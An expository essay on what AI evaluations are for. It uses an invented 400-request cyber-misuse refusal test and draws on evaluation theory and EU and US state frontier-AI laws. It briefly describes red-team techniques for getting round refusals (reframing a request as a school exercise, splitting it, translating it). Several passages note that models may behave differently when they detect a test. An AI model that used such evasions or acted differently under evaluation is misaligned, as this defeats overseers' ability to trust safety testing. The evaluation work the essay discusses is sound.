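# The purposes of AI evaluations and the conflicts between them

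## What AI evaluations are and who uses their results

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, together with an interpretation of the result. The companies that build AI models run evaluations during development and before a release. Government institutes, specialised testing firms and university researchers run them too. A developer may use the results to decide whether to delay a release, an official may use them to check whether a company has followed the law, and a firm that wants to automate its customer service may use them to choose a product.

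The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, some people use it only for tests of a model and its outputs, while others include studies of a deployed model's effects on users and society. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers for *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* and took the broad view that evaluators measure and anticipate the behaviour of AI systems and their social impact "to inform decisions about their use". They also point out that the word has two senses in the EU's AI Act, measuring how capable a model is (Article 51) and finding the risks it poses (Article 55). The meaning of "capability evaluation" varies too. Developers and regulators use such tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, while a company considering the system wants to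 know whether it can do a particular job.

### The parts of an evaluation

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a language model. Its testers write 400 requests for help with cyber attacks, such as requests for working ransomware or a fake bank login page. They send each request to the model once, with the developer's normal safeguards switched on, and count the refusals. The model refuses 360 requests, or 90 per cent, and helps with the other 40.

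A reader of that figure needs to know what was tested. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output; a system combines one or more models with the other parts of a usable product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface and web access, as an example of a system. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests, so a model that answers 40 of the 400 on its own might answer only a handful behind the filter. One model can also have many versions, with different further training, tools or safeguards. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments on general-purpose AI that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows for this. A tester who writes only "we tested the model" therefore leaves out which version was tested and what other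 parts, if any, were included. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the government institutes that met in San Diego in 2025 agreed that whole systems should be tested, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to do it.

The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the word for two pieces of software. An agent harness lets a model act over many steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. An evaluation harness hands out the tasks, records what happens and adds up the scores. The harness in the invented test only passes on each request and stores the answer. If the testers had asked the model to break into a practice network, the score would have reflected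 both the model and the agent harness, whose tools might have mattered as much as the model.

A task is a single test item with a defined input and a standard of success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so evaluators often run several trials per task. The invented test has 400 tasks and one trial of each. If those 400 requests were a random sample from a larger pool, sampling error alone would mean that the refusal rate for the whole pool could be anywhere between about 87 and 93 per cent. Testers seldom have a random sample of what attackers will ask, so the real uncertainty is greater.

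Somebody also has to decide what counts as a refusal. A program can search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", a person can read all 400 answers, or a second language model can grade them against a written rubric. Each method will stumble over an answer that opens with an apology and goes on to supply the code. In the coding scheme of *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, errors and malformed answers count as outputs alongside refusals, and a scoring rule has to put them somewhere too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators who use a model as grader to check its verdicts against human judgement on a representative sample. (The Network has ten members, among them the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan.)

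The scoring rule also determines how the results of repeated trials are combined. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of refusing any request on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it refuses an attacker all ten times in ten attempts is only about 35 per cent, although the model is the same. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish the criterion, the quality that evaluators care about, from the metric, the formula that puts a number on it. They warn that people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice. In the example, the criterion is something like "gives attackers no help", and the metric is the share of requests refused at the first attempt.

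The test produces a percentage, 400 transcripts (complete records of each trial) and a note of the settings, if the testers kept one. The Network recommends that they keep all of it, because without the settings nobody else can reproduce the result or fully understand the logs. The last step is to interpret the score, which requires information from outside the test. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim asks whether this same score, 90 per cent, is excellent or merely good, and answers, "It depends." Evaluators can compare the score with that of an earlier version of the model, a rival model, or people who took the same test, and the number means something different in each comparison.

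### Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, whether the ability is useful, such as writing a working program, or worrying, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in someone else's program. Safety evaluations, in the narrower sense used here, measure how a model behaves and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the technical measures developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

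The 400-request test is a safety evaluation. It does not measure how dangerous the model would be if it always complied. A weak model and a strong one would both score 90 per cent if they answered the same 40 requests with ransomware, even if only the strong model's ransomware worked.

To find out how strong a model is, testers need elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to get the model to show the most it can do. Models often fall short of their best under default settings, so a tester who relies on those settings will underestimate them. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents elicitation as a guard against that mistake. Too much elicitation leads testers to overestimate the model, because if they adjust their prompts until the score on a particular set of items peaks, the score partly reflects the repeated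 adjustment. The Network therefore suggests, as a starting point, that testers tune on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and report the score only on items kept separate.

Refusals interfere with a capability test, so testers may reword prompts to reduce them or ask the developer for a version without safeguards. In the invented test, however, the testers want to count refusals. A reader should therefore look early for a record of whether the safeguards were on.

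Evaluators also choose between methods. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so people can use it to compare models or track progress over time. The 400 requests would become a benchmark if several developers ran the same set in the same way. In red-teaming, people or automated programs attack the system to find its weak points. After one of the 360 refusals, a red team would recast the request as a school exercise, split it into harmless-looking pieces or translate it, and keep trying until something worked or time ran out. Burden and colleagues associate benchmarks with averages and this kind of safety testing with extreme cases. For a red team, one reliable way round the safeguards is a serious finding, even if it barely changes the average over 400 requests.

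Neither method shows whether the answers would help anybody. To find out, researchers run a study with human participants, often called an uplift study. Some people attempt a task with the AI system, others attempt it with the tools they would otherwise have, such as an internet search, and the researchers compare how far each group gets. Carro and colleagues leave such studies out of their framework for capability evaluations because they measure the effect of the system's help on people rather than the system's own performance. In the example, an uplift study could show whether a novice got further with the 40 answers than with a search engine.

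### Whether the score measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. If the developer reports the 90 per cent as evidence of "resistance to cyber misuse", the test might not measure that resistance, for several reasons. The requests might come from a public list that the developer also used in training. They might be blunt, whereas a competent criminal would ask indirectly. And all 400 are harmful, so a model that refused every question about computers, including a nurse's question about resetting her password, would score 100 per cent. Anthropic advises testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and the cases where it should not, because teams that test only one side end up optimising for that side.

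A related worry is external validity, or whether test results carry over to ordinary use. Models sometimes behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and the Network concedes that evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions being tested.

An evaluator can still fairly claim that this version of the model, with these safeguards, refused 360 of these 400 requests. Each step from there to "the model is safe against cyber misuse" needs its own argument. How many of those steps someone must take depends on what they want to use the result for.

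### Who runs the tests and who reads them

Developers test their own models, and they have the best access and the most to lose from a bad result. A third-party evaluator tests a system it neither built nor sells. The EU's code sets a stricter standard for an "independent external" evaluator, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the code as requiring signatories to have such evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have already shown the model to be comparably safe to another or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter, which sets this duty, as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

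Most readers see only a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new system, its safeguards and the tests it went through, and never see a transcript. The term overlaps with "model card", and outsiders rely heavily on both. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists model and system cards as its source for records of testing and safeguards before release. A card might describe the 400-request test in one line. Manheim complains that many AI firms publish too little for users and policymakers to understand what the testers evaluated, and that reports sometimes omit the model version and the tools.

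*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Some readers compare the result with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires some action. If the developer in the example had promised a minimum refusal rate before release, that rate would be a threshold, and somebody would have to decide whether 90 per cent meets it.

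### Four questions about 360 refusals

Now put the invented result in front of four people.

A regulator asks whether the developer ran the required test properly, including which version the testers used, whether they followed the agreed procedure and whether anyone dropped inconvenient test items. If the rule requires only that the test take place, a refusal rate of 70 per cent might not change the regulator's answer.

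The developer's release committee needs to decide before the launch date whether 90 per cent is enough. Its members need to know how much harm the 40 answers could do, what other safeguards are in place and how the alternatives perform.

A safety team inside the company wants to know why 40 requests got through. The percentage is of little use to its engineers, who want to read the 40 transcripts and look for a pattern. Many of the requests might be framed as fiction, for example, or written in a language that the safety training covered poorly. The engineers want the results this week, and they want to rerun the test after each fix.

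A university researcher asks whether the finding holds for other models. Even a flawless test of one model gives her only one case, so she needs results from many models given the same requests under the same conditions. She also needs the developer to share enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.

In the language of programme evaluation, the study of how well public programmes work, these four people have different purposes. The Network tells evaluators to settle the purpose first because it "shapes every decision that follows", including the scoring and the reporting. That advice is easy to follow for one reader but may not be for four, and Manheim thinks some of the conflicts are fundamental. For instance, once the safety team has trained the model on the 400 requests, a high score on them no longer shows the release committee that the safeguards work. But tests take money and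 expert time, so the developer would much rather run one than four, if one can answer all four questions.

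## Four purposes of evaluation and how they apply to AI

The regulator, the release committee, the safety team and the university researcher each want something different from the 400-request test. Decades ago, a dispute about school curricula led people who study public programmes to name these differences.

### From two roles to four purposes

In 1963 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach argued that evaluators do more for education by helping to improve a course while it can still be changed than by appraising a product already on the market. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in a 1967 essay. Its German version, *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), separates the goals of evaluation from its roles. The goals are to answer questions of value, such as how well something works, whether it works better than an alternative and whether it justifies its cost. Scriven thought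 the method for answering them was much the same for a coffee machine, the plans for a house or a curriculum. The roles are the ways people use the answers, such as to revise a textbook, to decide which textbook to buy or to argue for a tax rise.

Scriven named two roles for evaluation. In formative evaluation, the organisation developing a curriculum keeps the findings and uses them to improve it. In summative evaluation, the findings go to outsiders, such as school officials deciding whether the finished curriculum is enough of an advance on its rivals to justify the expense. Robert Stake, another evaluation theorist, compared formative evaluation to a cook tasting the soup and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it (Clinton and Hattie, *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, 2024). Scriven rejected Cronbach's ranking of formative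 evaluation above summative. His counterexample was a set of successful but racist primary-school books from the late 1950s, which schools replaced only after an unfavourable summative evaluation.

Scriven's terms describe how people use a finding, not the test that produced it. Clinton and Hattie call it a fallacy to speak of "formative tests" and "summative tests", since people can interpret any test either way. They describe a dispute in New Zealand over e-asTTle, a set of school tests that Hattie helped develop. The government and teachers' groups wanted to label it "formative assessment", but teachers at first used it more for summative purposes. Similarly, either the safety team or the release committee could use the 400 cyber requests. Scriven also rejected the idea that a formative evaluation can be less rigorous than a summative one, because a careless formative evaluation sends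 developers in the wrong direction.

The division into formative and summative evaluation is too coarse for the readers of an AI evaluation. Clinton and Hattie describe summative evaluation as serving any decision maker who needs a conclusion for some reason other than developing the thing being evaluated. This puts the release committee and the regulator in the same group, and perhaps the researcher too. Scriven himself came to use a third term, and in *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation* he refers to formative, summative and ascriptive evaluation. He uses "ascriptive" for a judgement of value that people make for its own sake.

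In 1997 two other American evaluators published lists of purposes. Eleanor Chelimsky, who had led the evaluation division of the US Congress's audit office, listed accountability, development and knowledge. Michael Quinn Patton, in the third edition of *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, listed judging a programme's merit or worth, improving it and generating knowledge. The lists are nearly the same, each with a category for improvement, one for knowledge and a broad one for everything else. Chelimsky's accountability category could include studies of a programme's results or of its use of public money, and Patton's judgment category included audits as well as verdicts on merit.

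Melvin Mark, Gary Henry and George Julnes divided that category in *Toward an Integrative Framework for Evaluation Practice* (1999), and so arrived at four purposes. A scheme to retrain unemployed adults can illustrate them.

Oversight and compliance means finding out how far a programme follows statutes, regulations, mandated standards and other formal expectations. An inspector would check that the scheme admits only people who qualify and spends its grant only on what the grant allows. Assessment of merit and worth means reaching a well-founded judgement of a programme's value. Merit is how well the programme performs, and worth is how valuable that performance is to society. A scheme that trains excellent typists has merit, but it has little worth in a town where nobody hires typists.

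Improvement means giving timely feedback to the people who can change the programme. The scheme's instructors might learn in the third week that parents are dropping out because the class ends after the nursery closes. Knowledge development means discovering or testing general claims within a programme, for instance whether cash bonuses keep adults in training of any kind. *The Evaluation Purposes Visualization* (Azzam and Donaldson, 2024) likens this purpose to basic research because the evaluator has more control over the questions and methods and wants to contribute to theory. Its historical example is the Eight-Year Study of 1933 to 1941, led by Ralph Tyler, which compared progressive school curricula with traditional ones.

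Mark, Henry and Julnes separated compliance from merit because a programme can obey every rule and still not work. The retraining scheme could admit the right people and file every report on time, yet leave its graduates no more likely to find a job than neighbours who never enrolled. It could also break a rule about class sizes and work well. If evaluators put both questions under the heading of accountability, a reader may take a clean inspection for a sign of success. It is easy to make the same mistake about an AI developer that has run every test the law requires.

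The division into four purposes is a convenience, and other evaluators have counted differently. Azzam and Donaldson draw the purposes of evaluation as rivers running into an ocean of "societal improvement". Their chart includes social justice, an approach that Ernest House introduced in 1975 under the influence of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Someone evaluating an AI system on behalf of the people it affects could fairly say that none of the four purposes quite describes the work. The four are useful here because they match the regulator, the release committee, the safety team and the researcher.

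### Four modes of inquiry

Mark, Henry and Julnes distinguished an evaluation's purpose from the kind of inquiry it involves. They described four kinds of inquiry, which they called inquiry modes.

Description means measuring events, services, characteristics or outcomes. Testers who count 360 refusals are describing the model, and so is an analyst who records how often a released chatbot refuses harmless questions.

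Classification means grouping things and looking for a structure underneath them. The safety team would be classifying if it sorted the 40 harmful answers by the kind of request that produced them. Burden and colleagues cite a more ambitious case, in which Guinet and colleagues used psychometrics, the statistics of human testing, to infer language models' ability in eighth-grade mathematics. They wanted to get from the observed scores to an ability that might explain them.

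Causal analysis tests whether one thing causes another, and how. Suppose the developer has two copies of a model that differ only in one stage of safety training. If the copy with that stage refuses 360 of the 400 requests and the copy without it refuses 300, the testers have good reason to attribute the difference to that stage. Comparisons between unrelated models seldom support such a conclusion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) discusses large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. When researchers adapt two such models to many tasks and compare their combined scores, it is hard to tell whether the higher-scoring model was better or was adapted more skilfully.

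Values inquiry is the study of what people value and of the standards behind a judgement. An evaluator could ask hospital staff, security professionals and victims of fraud how they would weigh one leaked phishing page against ten refusals of harmless questions. Leaderboards usually rank models by accuracy alone. Bommasani and colleagues want readers to be able to change the ranking to reflect how much they value, say, accuracy, fairness and energy use. In an early attempt at this, Ma and colleagues rank models by a utility function that the user specifies.

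The same purpose can call for different modes of evaluation. Compliance and merit, for example, can each require description or causal analysis. If a law requires a developer to run a test, a regulator needs only to describe what the developer did. If the law requires safeguards that reduce a risk, somebody has to show that the safeguards caused the reduction. In judging merit, the release committee would usually like causal evidence about harm, but if the model had refused 30 per cent of the requests instead of 90, a count would be enough to stop the launch.

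The safety team may need all four modes within a week. It counts the failures, sorts them into groups, decides which group matters most and then checks whether the fix worked. Deciding which group matters most is a value judgement, even if nobody calls it that. One study can also serve several purposes. For example, comparing the two copies might persuade the team to keep the training stage and give the researcher a first data point on whether such training works in general. So after settling the purpose, a planner still has to choose the mode, based on factors such as time, money and what people already know.

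### The lists that AI writers have drawn up

Bommasani and colleagues name three purposes of AI evaluation. The first, tracking progress, means measuring how good models are and working out how to build better ones. The second, understanding, means learning how models behave, including on different kinds of data. The third, documentation, means summarising that behaviour for people with different needs. They argue that one evaluation can serve all three. If evaluators measured a model's persuasiveness directly, engineers would see what to improve, researchers would see what the model could do, and policymakers would understand the implications for disinformation more easily than from a composite score. They warn that a score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, could mislead policymakers.

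This list is for researchers. "Progress" includes both improving one model and learning which methods work in general. "Documentation" means passing findings on, without specifying how readers will use them. A regulator and a purchaser may both read the same document but need to settle different questions. Bommasani and colleagues mention audits, but as something that may help documentation and transparency. The list doesn't include checking whether a developer has followed a rule or deciding whether a model is good enough.

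The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, considered evaluation as a means of accountability. Its *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) lists three uses for AI evaluations: improving an organisation's internal processes, assuring outsiders that a system is trustworthy, and validating claims about it. Validating a claim means checking whether the system performs as its maker says it does, within the limits the maker has stated. NTIA notes two advantages of validation: the finding is more likely to be a plain yes or no, and American consumer protection law often provides remedies against false commercial claims.

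Claim validation has the same weakness as compliance, since a system can meet every claim its maker makes and still be poor. If the developer in the example claims only that its model refuses "most blunt requests for ransomware", 360 refusals out of 400 may well support the claim, but the release committee learns very little. NTIA therefore describes another kind of evaluation, in which the evaluator applies criteria that do not depend on the maker's claims. It also recognises that choosing the criteria can require values inquiry, for example to decide which differences in treatment count as unacceptable discrimination. NTIA's three uses leave out knowledge development, in which a researcher seeks a finding that holds across systems. The agency wanted to know how the public could come to trust particular systems.

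Burden and colleagues instead started from published papers, coded each by its goals, methods and authors, and grouped the results into six "paradigms", or research traditions. Benchmarking is the largest, with 72 papers, or 57 per cent. "Evals", in the narrower sense, test for unsafe behaviour, often by red-teaming. Construct-oriented work, such as the mathematics study by Guinet and colleagues, infers underlying abilities, while exploratory work tests a hypothesis about how a system behaves. The real-world impact paradigm, with only four papers, measures what happens when people use a system, often in randomised trials. TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) comes from software engineering and is used to establish guarantees or limits on how badly a system can perform.

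A paradigm in this sense is partly a purpose and partly a mode. Benchmarking is mostly description, construct-oriented work is close to classification, and real-world impact studies are mostly causal analysis. The three motivations that Burden and colleagues coded, comparison, understanding and assurance, are a better guide to purpose. Improvement is not one of them, although they note that developers can respond to the failures red teams find by training the model further. Compliance appears only as one of the things regulators look for, and the summary of the six paradigms does not list regulators as typical evaluators in any of them. The method probably explains some of this, because a company's weekly tests and an official's inspection rarely become published papers.

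| Purpose in the 1999 framework | Bommasani and colleagues | NTIA | Burden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and compliance | No entry | Validating claims, in part | Assurance, in part |
| Merit and worth | No clear entry | Assuring outsiders | Comparison and assurance |
| Improvement | Tracking progress | Improving internal processes | No entry |
| Knowledge development | Understanding | No entry | Understanding |

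Each of the three lists reflects its makers' own work, and a planner who used only one would overlook at least one of the four readers. None of them separates merit from worth. That distinction determines whether a public programme deserves its budget. The corresponding question for an AI system is whether society is better off with it in use, and evaluators can hardly begin to answer that until they have decided what they are evaluating.

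### What the programme is

A public programme usually has a budget, a staff and a group of people it is supposed to help, so evaluators know roughly what it includes. An AI evaluation could assess at least three things: the model, the developer's safety process or the deployment.

A model by itself is more like the textbooks and lesson plans that Scriven wrote about than like a programme. A curriculum does nothing until a teacher uses it, and the results depend partly on the teacher. Bommasani and colleagues similarly describe foundation models as intermediate goods that somebody must adapt before they are useful. Scriven's questions apply well to such goods. Evaluators can judge a model's merit, for example how reliably it refuses harmful requests, much as they would judge a textbook's. The model's worth depends on who uses it and what they would have used instead.

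The safety process is the work that the developer's staff do to find and reduce risks, including testing, reading transcripts, reporting incidents and deciding when to hold back a release. This looks much more like a programme, since it has staff, procedures and a budget, and outlasts any one model. Commenters to NTIA asked for evaluation of such processes as well as systems' performance. In the example, an evaluator of the process would want to know whether anybody read the 40 harmful answers and whether the launch date could have moved. The refusal rate doesn't show either, because a careless company might score 95 per cent on easy requests, and a company with an excellent process might record a low score honestly and postpone the release.

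Deployment is the system in use, with its filters, its users and the people those users affect. Here an evaluator can look for actual harm and benefit, such as criminals who obtained working code or a nurse who could not get help with her password. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation to show how much the choice of what to evaluate matters. Evaluators can check a model's outputs for factual errors, but they need user studies to learn whether people believe the errors, and studies of the wider systems through which information travels to learn how the errors spread.

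Evaluators have put most of their effort into the model. According to a review that Weidinger and colleagues cite, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 per cent considered the broader context. This matters little to a safety team looking for faults in the model, but it matters a good deal to anyone judging worth, because the evidence on worth comes almost entirely from deployment. Regulators will often need evidence about the process instead, so careful evaluators state what they are evaluating as well as the purpose.

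### Where AI systems differ from programmes

Speed is the most obvious difference. A retraining scheme may run for years in roughly the same form, so a two-year study can still inform the next budget. Developers often replace or update a model within months. Burden and colleagues observe that studies of real-world impact are mostly slower than AI development, which makes it hard to provide timely information about new systems. Repeating a test for each version is also expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a broad benchmark suite from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for open ones, even though two developers waived their fees.

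When new versions of a model are released quickly, formative and summative evaluation overlap, though they remain distinct. A result used to decide whether to release one version also shows the developer what to fix in the next. Scriven noted a similar overlap in curriculum development, where a well-run field trial could also serve as a summative evaluation of an early draft. Speed is a bigger problem for establishing worth and general knowledge, because both take time. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing claims that hold for more than one version. A finding about why a type of safety training fails in some languages may apply to the next model too, while a finding that one model refuses 90 per cent of certain requests may be out of date within months. The safety process also changes more slowly than the models it is applied to, so it is better suited to a long study.

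A second difference is who writes the test. The government that pays for a large public programme can commission outside evaluators. The developer that trained an AI model often also chooses the test items, runs the test, interprets the score and writes the public account. Scriven thought that curriculum developers were often too enthusiastic about their own projects, and that evaluators who came to share the developers' aims easily lost the independence they needed. He recommended using different people for formative and summative evaluation where possible. Public programmes therefore face the same problem, but it is much greater in AI. Outsiders may be unable to repeat an AI developer's test, partly because, as NTIA notes, trade secrets can prevent it. Where standards do not yet exist, evaluators have to earn trust through their choice of criteria and methods, which is harder for a developer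 judging its own product than for an outsider.

General-purpose AI also lacks the stated goal that most programmes have. The legislature that funds a retraining scheme says what the scheme is for. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say exactly what evaluators should measure. Other products also have unforeseen uses, such as drugs that doctors prescribe for conditions the original trials did not cover, but versatility is the selling point of a chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues add that a long relationship between a person and a chatbot may create risks that a short test cannot reveal.

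Evaluators of public programmes have some experience with unclear goals. Scriven wanted them to judge how good a course is, not merely how well it meets its authors' aims. This approach suits open-ended AI systems better than checking them against a specification does. But the evaluator must then find and defend the standards, so values inquiry becomes a larger part of the job.

The most troubling difference is that an AI model can respond to being tested. Evaluators of programmes know that people react to them, as when teachers coach pupils for an examination or office staff tidy their files before an inspection. Scriven even worried that testing a child on a concept too early could disturb how the child came to understand it. The curriculum itself stays the same whether or not an evaluator is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when tested, because its developer has trained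 it on the test items or because something in the prompt suggests a test.

Evaluators of a retraining scheme can avoid such reactions by using records that people keep for other reasons, such as tax returns that show who found work. The nearest equivalent for AI is evidence from ordinary use. Weidinger and colleagues see promise in WildBench, a benchmark that researchers built from real users' conversations with chatbots. Test items that resemble everyday requests should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but developers can train on them once they are public.

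When a model behaves differently during a test, the damage depends on the test's purpose. A regulator who only needs to know that a required test took place loses little if the model behaved unusually well during it. The same behaviour could be disastrous for the release committee, which assumes the model will refuse customers' requests as it refused the testers'. The safety team might spend time fixing faults that appear only in tests, or miss those that appear only outside them. The researcher is in the best position, since she can study the change itself by presenting the same request with and without signs of a test and measuring the difference.

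## Evaluating for oversight and compliance

A regulator examines the 400-request test to find out whether the developer did what a rule required. The finding may lead to a fine, so the developer's lawyers will look for faults in it, and campaigners may do the same if it favours the company. So the regulator has to state the duty and how it checked whether the developer met it, and keep evidence that outsiders can examine and dispute. It cannot fine a company because of an engineer's hunch about why 40 requests got through, although a safety team can act on that hunch.

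### What a compliance evaluation needs

Evaluators need to specify which legal duty a test serves, because a test that is relevant to one duty may be irrelevant to another. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act concerns "catastrophic risk". The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A criminal who asks a chatbot for ransomware and then uses it is overseeing the attack himself, so the 400-request test probably measures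 nothing that the RAISE Act covers. The same test could count as evidence under the EU's Code of Practice, which lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must assess.

Someone also has to set the rules of the test before anyone sees the results. Suppose a law required a refusal rate of at least 90 per cent. The developer's 360 refusals out of 400 requests would just meet it. If five of those refusals open with an apology and then supply the code, a strict grader would count only 355, and the model would fail with 88.75 per cent. If the developer instead counts all 360 but drops eight of the 40 answered requests as badly worded, the rate rises to almost 92 per cent. Either decision may be reasonable, but a developer who makes it after seeing the results can choose whether the model passes.

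A result should also be repeatable. If the model has a 90 per cent chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, nearly half of all reruns will produce fewer than 360 refusals out of 400. A developer could therefore pass one day and fail the next without changing the model. A workable rule states the number of trials and a margin of error. It might fail a developer only if the whole uncertainty range lies below 90 per cent, which puts the risk of a wrong result on the public, or pass one only if the whole range lies above, which puts that risk on the company. Whoever writes the rule should make this choice, not the statistician who applies it.

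Records let people who were not present check a claim. For compliance, they need to include dates as well as transcripts and settings, because many duties must be met when a model is released. Results also need to be comparable, because a regulator should treat two companies alike. If one developer sends each request once and another sends it ten times, the second will find more failures and seem worse because it tested more thoroughly.

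RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), written partly for companies with duties under the EU's AI Act, sorts its advice on validity and reproducibility into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Any evaluation needs all four, but design and documentation are especially important for compliance, because a regulator that neglected them could lose a case despite being right about the model.

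### What the laws require

A law can require a developer to run a test, to report on the tests it ran, or to let an auditor check whether it followed its own policy. Checking compliance with each requirement takes different evidence. To check a test, an inspector needs the transcripts and settings. To check a report, the inspector needs the published document, its date and enough of the underlying record to see whether the summary is honest. To check whether the company followed its policy, an auditor needs its internal files and probably needs to talk to some of its staff.

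The European Union comes closest to requiring a test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Act does not name a particular test. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice narrows the choice. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), the chapter requires evaluations that address a specific systemic risk through described scenarios, meet high scientific and technical standards, and match how people will probably use the model. Developers who sign the Code also report their results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

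The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow it to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can test a model when the documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A European official who doubted the developer's account of the 400 requests could therefore arrange a new test. None of the American state laws described below gives officials a comparable power.

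California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All three rely on a "frontier AI framework", a document setting out how the developer will assess and manage catastrophic risks.

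New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties, and how the results affect its release decisions. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a summary, which can be part of a system card, of the assessments it made under the framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek a penalty if the company fails to publish, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

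New York therefore requires developers to report on their tests, but which tests they must run depends on their own frameworks. A company whose framework promises a cyber test before every release risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it skips one, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Promising less leaves a company with fewer obligations, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. The framework also affects when a new report is due, because developers must report again after they have "substantially modified" a model, and each developer sets out in its framework how it decides that this has happened. Two companies could make the same change to their models, and only one might have to publish a new report. An official can check each company against its own framework but would struggle to compare the two.

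State agencies may make up for some of this. The Act authorises rules that add reporting or publication duties, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new state office, called DIGIT, that will oversee the large developers. The governor has also launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The Act does not oblige developers to give the centre special access to their models, so its tests may depend on a company's goodwill or on the public version of a model. On 17 November 2026 the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

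California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for much of this. It too requires frameworks and reports, and it doesn't prescribe any test or outside audit.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor states whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, assesses the company's internal controls, explains the audit method and signs the report. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent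 in the laws of California or New York.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. During 2027 a large developer must therefore summarise for Illinois the assessments it made under a framework that the state does not yet require. The developer will presumably use the frameworks that California and New York require.

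SB 315 comes closest to the definition of a compliance evaluation given above. The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the developer may show them only at its offices and restrict note-taking. Developers must also publish their summaries of assessments in a machine-readable format, which should make comparison easier. But the Act does not require the auditor to test a model. If the developer's framework had promised the 400-request test, the auditor would check that the company ran it and that the published summary matched the transcripts. The company's own release threshold would still determine whether 90 per cent was good enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification, which is fair, although the developer writes much of what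 the auditor verifies.

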